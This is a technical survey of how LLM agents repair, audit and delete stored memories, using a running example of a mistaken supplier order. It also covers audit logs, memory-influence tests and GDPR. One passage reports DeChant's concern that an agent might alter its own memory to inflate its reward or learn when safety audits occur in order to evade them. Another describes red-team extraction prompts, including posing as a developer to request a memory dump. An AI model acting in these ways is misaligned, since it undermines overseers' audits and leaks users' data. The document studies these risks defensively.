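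The system should withdraw the records before it starts rebuilding them. Otherwise, as *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) points out, a request that arrives during the rebuild may read the corrected fact alongside an old summary. If a rebuild fails, the system should leave the record withdrawn and add it to the next round of repairs. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) includes this in its revision rule, which covers everything downstream of new changes and earlier failed checks.

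An agent answers less accurately if a false fact is corrected but the conclusions drawn from it stay in memory. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) simulated a supply-chain assistant that received 24 facts in each run, six of them false. The assistant drew conclusions from these facts, and the experimenters corrected each false one 20 steps after it arrived. On 462 later questions, the assistant was right 90.7% of the time with the outdated conclusion still in memory and 99.6% of the time without it.

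Existing products mostly leave such conclusions in place. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (Orogat and Mansour, 2026) notes that Mem0 overwrites the old fact and Zep closes one link at a time, but neither re-examines the facts that depend on what changed. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems, including these two, after a source had been deleted, corrected or made obsolete by a change of tool. The systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected records in use.

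Zhao and colleagues' method, MemoRepair, withdraws all affected records before repairing any, so none stayed in use. This result follows from their assumption that the store tracks every dependency. After corrections in a set of tool-use logs, MemoRepair restored only 45.1% of the records it considered repairable, and attempting every possible repair raised this to just 48.8%. The rest stayed withdrawn, so a large repair is likely to leave gaps in memory.

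### Truth maintenance

Finding dependent records is an old problem in AI. In 1979, Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that stores each belief with the reasons for it. When a premise fails, the program finds the beliefs that have lost their support, then the beliefs that relied on those. It keeps any belief that has another sound reason. If the finance director had separately told the agent that Omar in finance clears moves to Bolt, entry 4 could keep that duty after the correction.

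Johan de Kleer's 1986 version of the truth maintenance system records the sets of assumptions under which each belief holds, so it can keep several contexts at once (*PACMI*, 2026). An agent could keep one set of conclusions for each Omar until the manager replied.

A classical program could list the reasons for each belief because its own rules had produced it, but a language model writes a summary without a reliable list of what it used. *PACMI* applies truth maintenance to agent memory, but annotators supplied the links between records in its benchmark. The system in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) has a model extract the reasons from dialogue, though the model sees only part of the store.

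The links from a stored answer to its sources may not have to be complete, but leaving some out can let an error go unnoticed. Suppose a change of supplier needs at least two of four approvals, and three people have approved, so the agent stores "approved". The agent might link that answer only to approvals whose individual loss would change it. It would then record no links, because two approvals would remain if any one person withdrew. If two people later withdrew, the stored answer would be wrong, and the system would have no link to follow back to it.

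Chae and colleagues show that the system only needs to record a certificate, their term for a set of inputs that settles the answer whatever the others are. Any two of the three approvals form one. If either person whose approval is in the recorded certificate withdraws, the system checks all four approvals again, stores the new answer and records a new certificate. If the third person withdraws instead, the answer can't change, so the system doesn't need to check. Their proof assumes fixed rules, correct calculation and access to every input during the recheck.

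In the simulation, only about a quarter of the dependent conclusions needed repair. At the greatest depth, a model that listed the records supporting each conclusion identified about half of the true dependencies. Across all depths, following its links reached 95% to 100% of the wrong conclusions, while following the same number of randomly chosen links, matched for accuracy, reached about two-thirds.

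These were yes/no questions with strict logical rules and plenty of redundant support. On chains of factual lookups, a change near the start altered at least 94% of the answers that depended on it, so the system could safely skip far less. One model also used about 100,000 tokens per run to list the links, while the selective repairs saved only about 2,500. For a small store, it is simpler to rebuild everything that might be affected.

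### Event sourcing

Truth maintenance identifies what to rebuild, and event sourcing preserves the material for rebuilding it. This method from software engineering records every change as a permanent event in a log that only grows, and *ESAA* (2026) describes the current state as a projection of those events. If Sₙ is the state after event eₙ, then

Sₙ = apply(Sₙ₋₁, eₙ)

A bank account works this way. The balance is the sum of all deposits and withdrawals, and the bank corrects a mistaken deposit by adding a reversing entry instead of erasing the original one.

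Language models complicate the replay, because they may respond differently the second time. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) caches each model response, so replaying the log makes no new calls and reproduces the same state exactly. That is useful for finding out what happened, but reusing every response would also reproduce the wrong Omar. To repair the store, the system has to call the model again for responses that depended on entry 2 and reuse the rest, so it needs dependency links as well as a log.

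Restoring an earlier version of the whole memory doesn't require links. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that does this from a log and saved snapshots when a user asks to undo something. For the Bolt error, going back to 2 March would remove the wrong Omar, but also everything else the agent had learned in the seven weeks since. A full rollback is better suited to errors that someone notices at once.

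### Three designs from 2026

ECHO, from the company XDream Robotics, keeps evidence separate from interpretations, which can be replaced. A fast process permanently saves each event with its speaker, time and order. Slower processes then interpret the event and add a record, revise one, or change nothing. The system can rebuild its search indexes from the saved records at any time. If one valid record answers a question, the agent can use it. If there is no valid record, the evidence is missing. If several valid records conflict, the agent must report the conflict or decline to answer.

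ECHO would keep the manager's message despite the misreading, and a later revision could replace entry 2. But Qian and colleagues point out that a system can accurately trace a wrong reading to its source, so a working link doesn't prove the reading is right.

Qian and colleagues report 56.27% accuracy for ECHO and 51.74% for Mem0, but the figures come from a spreadsheet that doesn't give the number of questions or show whether the systems used the same answering model. In an earlier test on 91 matched questions, Mem0 answered 59 correctly and ECHO 38. Both tests measured answers in general. They still plan to test corrections and withdrawn statements, among other things.

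Brady (2026), in *Springdrift*, describes an agent that writes to ten append-only stores, including facts, tasks, emails and past cases. It works out its current state by replaying them in order, and an operator can trace any fact to the step that created it. When two facts compete for the same place, the system keeps the one with the higher confidence. Confidence falls by half every 30 days by default:

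cₜ = c₀ × 2^(−t/30)

This rule could undo a correction. If the value naming the wrong Omar has a confidence of 0.9 and the right one is added the next day with 0.8, the older value's confidence has fallen only to about 0.88, so the system keeps the wrong Omar. An explicit correction should take priority regardless of the scores. By default, the system loads only the last 30 days of facts at startup, so a repair in May would require reading the March entries from the files.

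Brady ran Springdrift for 23 days with one operator, and separately tested its search on 800 synthetic cases. During the deployment, the agent diagnosed faults in its own infrastructure, which shows the logs were useful. Brady presents this as an illustration, not proof that the design works in general.

In *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) record which version of a rule produced each consolidated row. In their example, a robot's attempts to grip a glass cup become one row recommending a force of 25 newtons. The row also contains the number of attempts, a confidence score, the rule version and a link to the last supporting event. Each consolidation run then adds an entry to the event log with the rule version, the range of events processed and the number of rows changed. Someone who finds a fault in version 3 of a rule can identify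 every row it produced.

In a test with 1,000 invented attempts, the system produced the expected row, and neither a second run nor a different order of events changed the result. But ordinary runs read only events that arrived since the previous run, so to correct an old event, an engineer would have to clear the affected rows and reapply the rule to the earlier events.

The design also skips free text, so it could not have produced the summaries about Omar. If a language model consolidated the events, two runs over the same events might give different results, and no one could inspect the rule behind them. Qin and colleagues would therefore require the log to record the model, prompt version and generation settings, and would hold back each new fact until a person approved it.

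No one has tested any of these three designs by planting an error and repairing everything derived from it. The better evidence on repair comes from the simulations by Chae, Zhao, Qin and Lu and their co-authors.

### Support outside the attached sources

All of these methods follow links, but the links a model attaches to its records are often incomplete. *Memory Is a Derivation*, by Hongjun Liu and Chen Zhao, measured this on 400 unedited records that models wrote from two sets of conversations, LoCoMo and HaluMem-Medium.

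Liu and Zhao examined each record twice. The first time, they used only the passages that the writing model had cited. The second time, they also used as many as 12 passages that a keyword search found in the earlier conversation, with a limit of 16 in all. They split each record into the separate claims it made. For example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence of the move, the job and the causal link. Two instances of a model judged each claim separately, and another settled disagreements without knowing which instance had given which answer. People who reviewed a sample agreed with the labels 96% of the time.

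| | LoCoMo | HaluMem-Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Records with insufficient citations | 42.5% | 51.0% |
| Share of those that the wider search supported | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| All records supported by citations alone | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| All records supported after the wider search | 79.5% | 77.0% |

A repair that follows links can therefore withdraw a sound record because its cited source is faulty, even though an uncited message still supports the record. It can also miss a record that used the faulty source without citing it. Missing links are probably common, because about half the records in each collection had inadequate citations.

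The wider search also found errors that were not apparent from the citations. One record stated that Tim had been learning the violin for about four months. The cited passages appeared to support this, but the fuller conversation showed that the four months referred to the piano. The wrong Omar is a similar error, in which a detail was attached to the wrong person.

A model can't reliably tell good records from bad ones, even with the extra passages. Liu and Zhao gave three models 391 records, 313 supported and 78 unsupported, and had them decide which to accept.

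| Checking model | Sound records with poor citations accepted: citations only → wider search | Unsupported records accepted: citations only → wider search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 82.1% → 93.8% | 84.6% → 80.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 58.0% → 95.5% | 66.7% → 76.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85.7% → 98.2% | 83.3% → 89.7% |

With more evidence, the models wrongly rejected fewer sound records, but two of them also accepted more unsupported ones. Liu and Zhao traced part of the problem to scattered evidence. They built 70 sets of examples in which a false record combined several statements that were plausible separately. When those statements came from different parts of a conversation, Qwen rejected only 8.6% of the false records in a single overall check. When irrelevant text replaced the plausible statements, Qwen accepted at most about 10% of the false records.

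Checking more details didn't solve this. When the experimenters asked the models to verify four more claims, all true, Gemma's acceptance of sound records fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%. Qwen's barely changed. Rejecting sound records also causes failures. In tests with a single memory slot, removing a sound record raised failures by at least 93 percentage points on questions that needed it, while distorting it raised failures by at least 84 points on questions the distortion affected.

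For the Bolt repair, the agent should follow the links and then search the whole store for "Omar", "Bolt" and "change of supplier". *TRACE* (2026) recommends searching broadly and then checking each candidate against the original messages, because a shared topic alone doesn't show that a record is invalid. For example, a new destination may invalidate a travel plan, but a later conversation about trains doesn't. Because the models often accepted unsupported records, a person should check any record that controls spending.

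The search should also cover records that lack correct information because of the error. A summary of quality control's duties should now mention moves to Bolt, but it has no link to entry 2 because the system didn't use that entry to write it. In *MemShift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same gap when they used a model's citations to track changes. The citations missed records that became relevant only later.

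### Where repair fails

If the firm has kept only "check with Omar in finance", the agent can't tell from its memory that the manager wrote just "Omar". It can mark the name as uncertain and ask the manager, who may not remember. Rewriting summaries from other summaries won't recover the original wording, which is also why Goyal and Ray's notes needed the raw history.

Even when the source messages survive, a merged record, like a merged node in DGMM, may not show which claim came from which message. The system then has to re-examine the whole record. Attaching sources to each claim is safer than attaching them to the record as a whole.

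A rebuild can also introduce new mistakes. Xu and colleagues tested this with values that depend on a person's own definitions, such as "important contacts" for people with a certain number of recent one-off meetings. They separate detecting a change from repairing it:

accuracy after the change = (1 − m) × r + m × a

Here m is the share of changed values that the system misses, r is the share of rebuilt values that are right, and a is the share of missed values that are right anyway. If the system misses nothing, its accuracy is r. After one definition changed, a memory that detected almost every affected value scored 6.7%, while one that detected none scored 7.5%.

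None of the four small open-weight models in these tests rebuilt more than 25% of such values correctly. Exact calculation got at least 91% right, and programs that the models wrote to do the calculation closed most of the gap. A stronger Claude model came close to exact calculation when it was given every relevant record. Counts and lists should therefore come from a program where possible. For summaries, the system can compare the new version with the old one. If the corrected supplier summary has the right Omar but has lost the condition about the Leeds supplier, the rebuild has fixed one error and introduced another. This comparison is especially useful after changing models, since the new model may misread passages that the old one read correctly.

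Some consequences of an error lie outside the memory store. Suppose the Leeds supplier slipped on 10 April, Omar in finance agreed to the change, and the agent ordered from Bolt. Correcting the records on 20 April doesn't cancel the order. Jiang (2026) argues in *Context Lake* that once agents have taken irreversible actions on inconsistent information, reconciling it later can't make those decisions sound. Jiang works for a company building a product to address this, but the point holds for any agent that spends money.

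The repair should therefore list the actions that relied on entries 2 to 5, which requires a log of the records the agent read before each action. Someone can then ask Omar in quality control whether to keep the order while it can still be cancelled. The agent could also reread the manager's message before placing any order it can't undo. It might then notice that the message names only "Omar", and ask which one.

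## Auditing what the agent remembered and how it read it

An auditor reviewing the Bolt order of 10 April can find the order in the firm's accounts. To find out why the agent placed it after asking the wrong Omar, the auditor has to answer five more specific questions, each with its own record.

| Question | Record needed | Effect of early or late interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| What was the agent told? | The manager's message of 3 March, with speaker and date | Easier with late interpretation, which depends on the original text. A system that interprets early may have deleted it |
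| What did it store? | Every version of each record, with the time and the model that wrote it | Easier with late interpretation, because there are fewer derived records to trace |
| What did it retrieve? | The exact text that reached the model | Usually easier with early interpretation, since late interpretation can take many rounds of searching |
| How did it read that text? | A statement of what it took the text to mean | Easier with early interpretation, because much of the reading is itself a stored record |
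| What did it then do? | The messages and the order, with their details and results | No difference |

If the system interpreted the manager's message in March, the auditor can find "check with Omar in finance" in the store. If it kept only the manager's words and chose between the two Omars on 10 April, the store contains just "Omar", which is accurate but doesn't explain why the agent messaged finance. Even the early interpretation explains only part of what the agent did, because the agent still had to decide on the day that a late delivery counted as a slip.

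Small omissions can make a log useless for an audit. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a log that lists a database call but leaves out the query and the data returned. Another log might show an email that an agent sent, but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier version. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contain, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent complied, however many events it holds. If the Bolt log has "approved: yes" without the approver's name, an auditing program should report "undecidable" instead of a pass.

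### Readings that leave no trace

Interpretation at recall is temporary. DGMM, for example, discards its working memory after use, so no record of the interpretation remains for an auditor. Dorsey and Huggins are still partly right to present auditability as a benefit of the design. Because ingestion only adds to the graph, an auditor could rebuild the graph as it stood on 10 April by ignoring everything acquired since, and then repeat the search. This works only if the search method is the same and consolidation hasn't merged anything in the meantime. Even then, the auditor learns what the agent recalled but not how the agent interpreted it.

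Running the model again on the same records can show that a reading was likely, but not that it guided the order. The original model may vary between runs, or its vendor may have withdrawn it. A newer model might notice that the message names only "Omar" and ask which one, which could lead the auditor to think that the agent had asked in April. Bao and colleagues found that models can differ widely on the same evidence.

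An agent needs to save more than its conclusion. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that inspects several files, decides which function is causing a test to fail, and compresses its work to a note that it has found the cause. If a later test contradicts this, the agent needs to know which observations supported the conclusion and what other explanations it rejected, but the note includes neither.

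The designer has to plan for auditing before the agent starts work. In their survey, Ding and colleagues counted 88 works that deal with audit and judged the coverage shallow. They warn that if a system doesn't record its justification for each action at the time, an auditor can only guess which retrieved record was responsible.

### What to log

For any action with real consequences, the agent should state its reading before it acts, so that it can't adjust the explanation to suit the result. The system then adds the action and its outcome. This is how the entry might look for an agent that interpreted the manager's message on the day:

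| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Reorder pallets. The Leeds delivery is two days late |
| Records retrieved | Full text of the manager's message of 3 March and of the delivery log, with the search terms used |
| Reading | "Slips" covers this delay. "Omar" means Omar in finance, whom the manager emailed on 3 March. He must agree before any order |
| Model version | Model name and release, prompt version and settings |
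| Time | 10 April, 09:14 |
| Action | Messaged Omar in finance at 09:15. He agreed at 10:02. Ordered 40 pallets from Bolt at 10:05 |

The third row shows the auditor both the mistake and the weak reason behind it. Without that row, the entry would look like a properly approved order.

The log should hold the text that reached the model, because a record's identifier can mislead. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) introduces MemUse, which captures each request on its way to the model because the software around a model may insert memories without saving them in its own history. A record can also arrive as a short preview, or with its end cut off by a length limit. If the limit had removed "but check with Omar first", the identifier alone would suggest that the agent had read that condition.

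The fields are not equally reliable. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates what the software records from what a model declares about itself. The software can reliably record which text it sent to the model. The reading is only declared by the model, which may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions. Writing the reading down first makes it more useful, but it is still the model's statement, not an observation of its computation.

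An auditor also needs to know that nobody has altered the log. Nian and colleagues rank the protection in four levels:

- **None:** anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed.
- **Append-only:** nobody can delete or reorder entries.
- **Hash-chained:** each entry includes a fingerprint computed from the one before, so a change to one entry breaks the links after it.
- **Signed:** an outsider can verify the entries without relying on the system that wrote them.

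In one set of tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model call takes. Yet only two of the approaches surveyed offered this kind of protection. It guards against tampering but not against error, since a signed log can still contain a misreading.

The log should stay outside the memory that the agent searches. If the agent stored its reading of "Omar" in that memory, a later search could return the reading as evidence, and a mistaken reading would seem to have a second source.

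### Comparing one recall with another

Dorsey and Huggins define three things that an auditor could examine in DGMM. The simplest is the recalled subgraph, R(q, t), the part of the graph that a cue q brings back at time t. If the system saves it, the auditor can see which claims and sources the agent recalled. A program can also test it against rules, such as requiring every recall before an order from Bolt to include the check with Omar.

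An auditor can also measure the change between two recalls for the same cue. The paper leaves the exact measure open but offers several versions. In one of them, N₁ and N₂ are the sets of nodes near a chosen node in the earlier and later recall:

change = 1 − |N₁ ∩ N₂| / |N₁ ∪ N₂|

In the Project X example, the first recall contains two claims, one from the project document and one from the analyst. If a later recall contains those two and three more from the analyst, the recalls share two claims out of five, so the change is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

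The number doesn't measure whether the change matters. The three new claims might only repeat the analyst's first report. Adding one retraction to a recall of 20 claims gives a change of 1 − 20/21, or about 0.05, even though the retraction might reverse the answer. The measure also covers only what the search returned. Dorsey and Huggins consider this a strength, because ordinary growth of the memory then doesn't register as change. But if the manager cancels the Bolt arrangement and the search misses the cancellation, the measure stays at zero.

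The last measure is the share of recalled weight that comes from each source. Each recalled claim v has a weight w(v). The weight for a source o is the sum over the claims that came from it, and its share is that sum divided by the total for all sources:

m(o) = Σ w(v), over recalled claims v from source o

p(o) = m(o) / Σ m(o′), over all sources o′

If the document's claim and the analyst's first claim each have weight 2, and the three later claims each have weight 1, the shares are as follows.

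| Source | First recall | Later recall |
|---|---|---|
| Project document | 2 of 4 = 50% | 2 of 7 = 29% |
| Analyst | 2 of 4 = 50% | 5 of 7 = 71% |

The document's share has fallen although the document hasn't changed. If the agent's assessment of Project X has become more pessimistic, this drop is a possible cause for the auditor to investigate. It doesn't establish that the analyst is right or that the four supporting reports are independent. The auditor would have to read the reports to find out whether they copy one another.

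As Dorsey and Huggins acknowledge, the calculation assumes that each claim has one source. Consolidation can break that assumption. Suppose the warehouse log and Omar both report the same late delivery, with weights of 3 and 1, so their shares are 75% and 25%. Once the system merges the two claims, the merged claim counts in full for both sources, so each has a share of 50%, whatever the original weights were.

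### A year with logged queries

*Memory-Orchestrated Semantic System (MOSS)* (Lacasse, Hatier and Baker, 2026) describes a memory system built for auditing that has been in daily use. MOSS keeps conversations as plain text files. A database on top of these files divides the conversations into segments and records a summary, a time, the people mentioned, the concepts and an estimate of mood for each.

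When a question arrives, the agent decides what kind it is and which features should count most. For example, it gives most weight to time for "When did we first discuss this?" A separate component turns the agent's request into SQL, the standard language for database queries, and the database runs the query without a language model. After seeing the results, the agent can revise its request up to 15 times before it answers. The system logs every call, so an auditor can read each query and run it again.

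One scholar has used MOSS since May 2025. By June 2026 it held 110,183 segments from about 44 million tokens of conversation and a catalogue of 163,494 files. It had gone through four generations of infrastructure and worked with models from three companies. This is good evidence that a memory of this design can last and remain usable after the models that read it are replaced. Lacasse and colleagues also report that the logs made failures easier to diagnose, because a wrong answer could be traced to a bad query or a gap in the index.

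They acknowledge that the year can establish little else, because it involved one user and one collection, with no controlled comparison against other memory systems and no benchmark results. They also point out that only the query's execution is reproducible, since a model writes the query and may write it differently next time. To reproduce old results, an auditor would also need a copy of the database from that time, because MOSS keeps adding segments and rebuilds the links between them whenever it restarts.

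Lacasse and colleagues go further and write that the logs and queries can always explain why the agent gave an answer. Those records show which rows the agent received but not how it understood them. If MOSS had returned the manager's message and the model had picked the wrong Omar, both the query and the index would have been sound. MOSS also answers most questions from summaries that a model wrote when it indexed the conversations, so it interprets a good deal at writing, though it keeps the original text for checking.

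### Who can see and change the memory

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, proposes four principles for an agent's memories of what it has done:

1. Users should be able to interpret the memories.
2. Users should be able to add or delete them.
3. Users should be able to separate them from the rest of the system.
4. Agents should not be able to edit them.

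DeChant argues that nobody can explain why an agent acted without an accurate history of what it did. People can interpret text and images directly, but DeChant expects most memories to be compressed and so interpretable only indirectly, through summaries and answers to questions such as "What was different this time?" Verbatim records meet the first principle best, and any store outside the model's weights largely meets the third.

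The fourth principle rules out repeatedly rewriting lessons unless the earlier versions are kept. DeChant worries that an agent whose reward depends on its own account of its performance could earn more by altering its memory than by doing better work. Separate software should therefore write the audit log instead of the agent. DeChant also warns that an agent could use its memories to learn when safety audits happen and what they cover, and then evade them, which is another reason to deny it access to the log. These are proposals, not findings, and users' ability to delete memories limits how complete any log can be.

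An audit usually comes after the agent has acted, but *Operative Contexts* argues that users should be able to see what an agent is relying on while they can still correct it. The paper distinguishes stored memory from the "operative context", the information that guides behaviour. It defines silent contextual misalignment as outdated, uncertain or misapplied information guiding an action without the user knowing. Its proposed stress tests check whether an agent revises its view after a conflict, keeps a memory within its proper scope, selects what the task needs and preserves uncertainty.

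For the Bolt order, the agent could have shown the manager a short notice: "Relying on your message of 3 March. I take 'Omar' to mean Omar in finance." The manager would probably have spotted the error in seconds. Showing the whole store would have worked less well, because a correct message from March doesn't show how the agent will read it in April.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of visibility helps. For *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers who used coding agents, and 11 couldn't tell which of their written rules the agent had followed. The researchers then built a system in which the agent reports the memories it is using and the developer can correct them or limit where they apply. In a study with 132 people, those using the system did better on programming tasks than those with automatic memory or hand-written memory files. Their understanding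 of what the agent remembered also matched its actual memory most closely on average, and they reported no extra workload. The study compared whole systems, so it can't separate the benefit of seeing the memories from that of being able to change them.

### Testing whether a record made a difference

A memory can reach the model without affecting what the model does. Xu and colleagues used MemUse to examine 8,000 attempts at programming tasks by an agent with one of three memory systems. A judge model assessed whether the agent had used each memory. It could count an action as using a memory only if the memory supplied something specific that the agent couldn't already see and hadn't already planned.

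Most of the memories were irrelevant to the task, and the agent made no use of 51% to 80% of the relevant ones. In 52% of the cases where it did act on a memory, it first did so at a later step than the one where the memory arrived, so an auditor who checked only the next action would miss about half of these effects. The final result is also a poor guide to a memory's effect, since 23% of the attempts in which a memory helped still failed, and 5 of the 16 in which a memory did harm succeeded.

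These judgments describe only what happened in each run, so they can't establish what the agent would have done without the memory. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody can read that from a log. The direct test is to remove the record and run the task again.

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an experiment with agents that keep notes in a simulated world. One of their four goals was to build as many five-block towers as possible. The world began with 12 blocks, enough for two towers, but an agent could make more by throwing a rock hard enough to break it. The researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's memory, then gave the edited and original agents five one-hour runs at each goal. The edited agent averaged two towers instead of six, and its scores on the other three goals didn't change.

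To test the Bolt order in the same way, the auditor would load the store and the model version from 10 April into a simulation, so that no real order went out. The agent would then handle the request perhaps ten times with the suspect record and ten times without it. If it messaged Omar in finance nine times with the record and twice without, the record almost certainly made a difference. If it messaged him eight times with the record and five times without, the difference could easily be chance.

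A record may matter even if removing it doesn't change the result. If the supplier summary and the plan repeat the wrong name, removing only the original misreading may change nothing, so the auditor has to remove every copy, as the researchers did with the rock. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) adds that a record the search never returned will also appear to have no effect. That record may still be useful for another request, so the test alone can't justify deleting it.

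When removing a record changes an agent's behavior, the record's meaning is not always the cause. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that removing stored lessons lowered agents' success in a set of web tasks, but replacing the words of those lessons with symbols such as "%$#&" hardly did. The presence of a block of text seems to have mattered more than its content. Changing one detail is therefore a useful second test. If the auditor replaces "finance" with "quality control" and the agent messages the other Omar, the content of the record determined the choice.

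Zhao and colleagues found that agents depended heavily on raw logs of earlier tasks but often ignored condensed lessons. The pattern held for larger models, though it was weaker for questions that a model could answer from general knowledge. If an agent interprets its experience when it writes to memory, an auditor gets a lesson that is easy to inspect, but these findings suggest that the lesson may have had little to do with what the agent did.

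The comparison should also cover the whole run. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) pairs runs with and without a memory from the same starting state, and checks whether the memory changes the first action, whether the change persists and whether the agent later recovers. An agent might message the wrong Omar, realise its mistake and then ask the right one. Both runs would end with the same order, but finance would have received a request it shouldn't have.

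### Logs too long to read

Reading the conversations in MOSS alone would take about 2,200 hours, or more than a year of full-time work, assuming three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. Any log of queries and readings would add to that time.

DeChant suggests training systems to give safety monitors summaries of only the actions that might cause concern. But such a summary brings back the problem of early interpretation. "Ordered from Bolt after Omar agreed" is a true summary of 10 April, but it leaves out the only fact the auditor needs.

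A program can avoid some of this by checking the fields of every entry, for example by listing all orders where the approver isn't the person the firm's rules require. People can then read the full entries for large orders and for a random sample of the rest. The random sample can turn up errors that nobody thought to write a check for. If 2% of orders rest on a misreading, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. Summaries can still help people navigate the log if each statement links to the full entry behind it.

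## Deleting records and complying with privacy law

A log detailed enough to explain the Bolt order also holds information about people who may never have used the agent. Suppose the manager wrote in March, "Elena's off until May after her operation, so Omar is approving suppliers." An auditor may need this message to confirm that Omar had authority that month, but it also records Elena's surgery. If Elena asks the firm to erase that detail, an append-only log doesn't allow it. In a hash-chained log, removing it would break the chain and look like tampering.

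A summary usually holds less personal data than the original message. "Omar approves suppliers until May" would serve the agent well enough without mentioning the operation. But the model might write "Elena has health problems", which nobody said, and that note could outlast the message. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) cites research in which 96% of the entries in ChatGPT's memory were not initiated by the user and 28% contained personal information.

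### What summaries leak and what deletion misses

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the business software company Workday, measured both sides of this trade-off. The researchers hid three random codes, such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829, in each of 500 LongMemEval histories. A model couldn't guess a code, so any answer containing one must have drawn on memory. The memory held the user's original messages, key personal facts, or one sentence per session.

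The researchers then tried to extract the codes by asking for them directly, asking what the agent remembered about the user, and posing as developers who needed a memory dump. The table gives averages for searches that fetched one, three or six records.

| What the memory held | Gemma 3 12B: correct answers | Gemma 3 12B: codes leaked | GPT-4o-mini: correct answers | GPT-4o-mini: codes leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
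| Original messages | 57% | 73% | 59% | 70% |
| Key facts | 52% | 29% | 54% | 28% |
| One sentence per session | 50% | 27% | 52% | 2% |

With original messages, fetching six records instead of one raised Gemma's correct answers from 46% to 66%, but also raised leaks from 47% to about 90%. With summaries, the number of records fetched made almost no difference on LongMemEval. On LoCoMo's longer histories, leaks from key facts rose from 20% to 34% as the search fetched more records.

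The study is better evidence that summaries protect passwords than that they protect diagnoses. Random codes are among the easiest details for a summary to lose, but Gemma's recall of facts that can be paraphrased barely changed (44% with original messages, 43% with summaries). A summary could easily still reveal Elena's operation.

Chen and colleagues tested deletion on 50 histories. When the memory held key facts, deleting only the original message left the code recoverable in 21% of cases with Gemma and 22% with GPT-4o-mini. Without any deletion, the figures were 21% and 20%. Three other methods left no code recoverable:

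- rewriting the summaries from the cleaned messages
- removing the code from every record and dropping any that were left empty
- replacing the code with a redaction marker in every record

A system can hardly output a random code after removing it everywhere, so these zeros mainly confirm that the deletion reached every copy of the text. Chen and colleagues did not test whether embeddings or caches retained traces, or whether paraphrased facts survived.

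### Secrets that other records imply

Even after an agent deletes every copy of a statement, its remaining records may imply it. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this by writing 456 secrets into long fictional conversations. In one, a user asks the agent to forget that the company hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. Four other records together imply this, though none states it: a contract names the firm, a filing names its owner, a record of a dinner names her husband, and a staff list gives his job.

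Let D be the records that state a secret and X the records the system deletes. A sufficient set S is a smallest combination of other records that implies the secret. The system has forgotten the secret when

D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every sufficient set S

Removing a secret from memory requires deleting every record that states it and at least one record from each combination that reveals it. This took an average of three deletions beyond the statement itself, and never more than five.

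Zhang and colleagues tested each deletion twice, first by asking about the secret through the agent's normal search, and then by giving the same model all the surviving records connected with the secret. The table shows the range of results across four models for a memory that kept every message verbatim.

| What the system deleted | Correct through normal search | Correct with the surviving records |
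|---|---|---|
| The statement and anything made from it | 57–60% | 96–99% |
| Also ten more messages, chosen by a model from 20 candidates | 8–11% | 41–46% |

A designer who tested only by asking the model would have concluded that the second deletion mostly worked. One model scored 7.5% with normal search and 41.4% when tested for what it could still work out, so normal search missed at least 82% of the secrets that the model could work out.

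The main fault was that the 20 candidates often left out the necessary records. With 60 candidates, the score with the surviving records fell by 12.5 to 23.9 points, although the system still deleted only ten messages.

Storing summaries instead of text did not clearly help. LightMem, which kept summaries and no original text, scored 39% to 43% after the larger deletion, about the same as the verbatim store. MemoryBank, which kept both, scored 72% to 76%. The researchers designed every secret to leave a trail, so the results don't show how often real secrets do. Deleting the trail can also remove records a firm needs for other reasons, such as the contract and the staff list.

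### The GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person. This includes inferences, so "Elena has health problems" counts as personal data even if it is false. Processing health data requires one of the extra justifications in Article 9. Five other rules directly affect what an agent should store.

| Rule | What the firm must do | Effect on agent memory |
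|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation, Article 5(1)(c) | Limit data to what its purpose requires | "It might be useful one day" is a weak reason to keep every word |
| Accuracy, Article 5(1)(d) | Take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data | Inferences need checking, which is easier with the source |
| Storage limitation, Article 5(1)(e) | Keep data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires | Each kind of record needs a time limit |
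| Rectification, Article 16 | Correct inaccurate data and complete incomplete data without undue delay | Corrections must reach summaries as well as messages |
| Erasure, Article 17 | Erase data on certain grounds, for example when it is no longer needed | Deletion must reach derived records |

These rules can favour either verbatim text or gist. Minimisation is a reason to store less, while accuracy can be a reason to keep the source until someone has checked the system's interpretation of it. The firm has to decide what each record is for. The manager's instruction about Bolt has a clear purpose while it remains in force, but the reason for Elena's leave probably has none once the agent knows who is approving suppliers.

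Despite the right to erasure, a firm can keep data that it needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with a legal claim, but only as far as it needs to. It might keep the record that Omar approved an order but still have to erase the record of the operation. The firm normally has one month to respond to a request, and up to two more if the request is complex. Article 5(2) also requires it to be able to show that it complies, so it needs some record of what it deleted.

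### Logging under the EU AI Act

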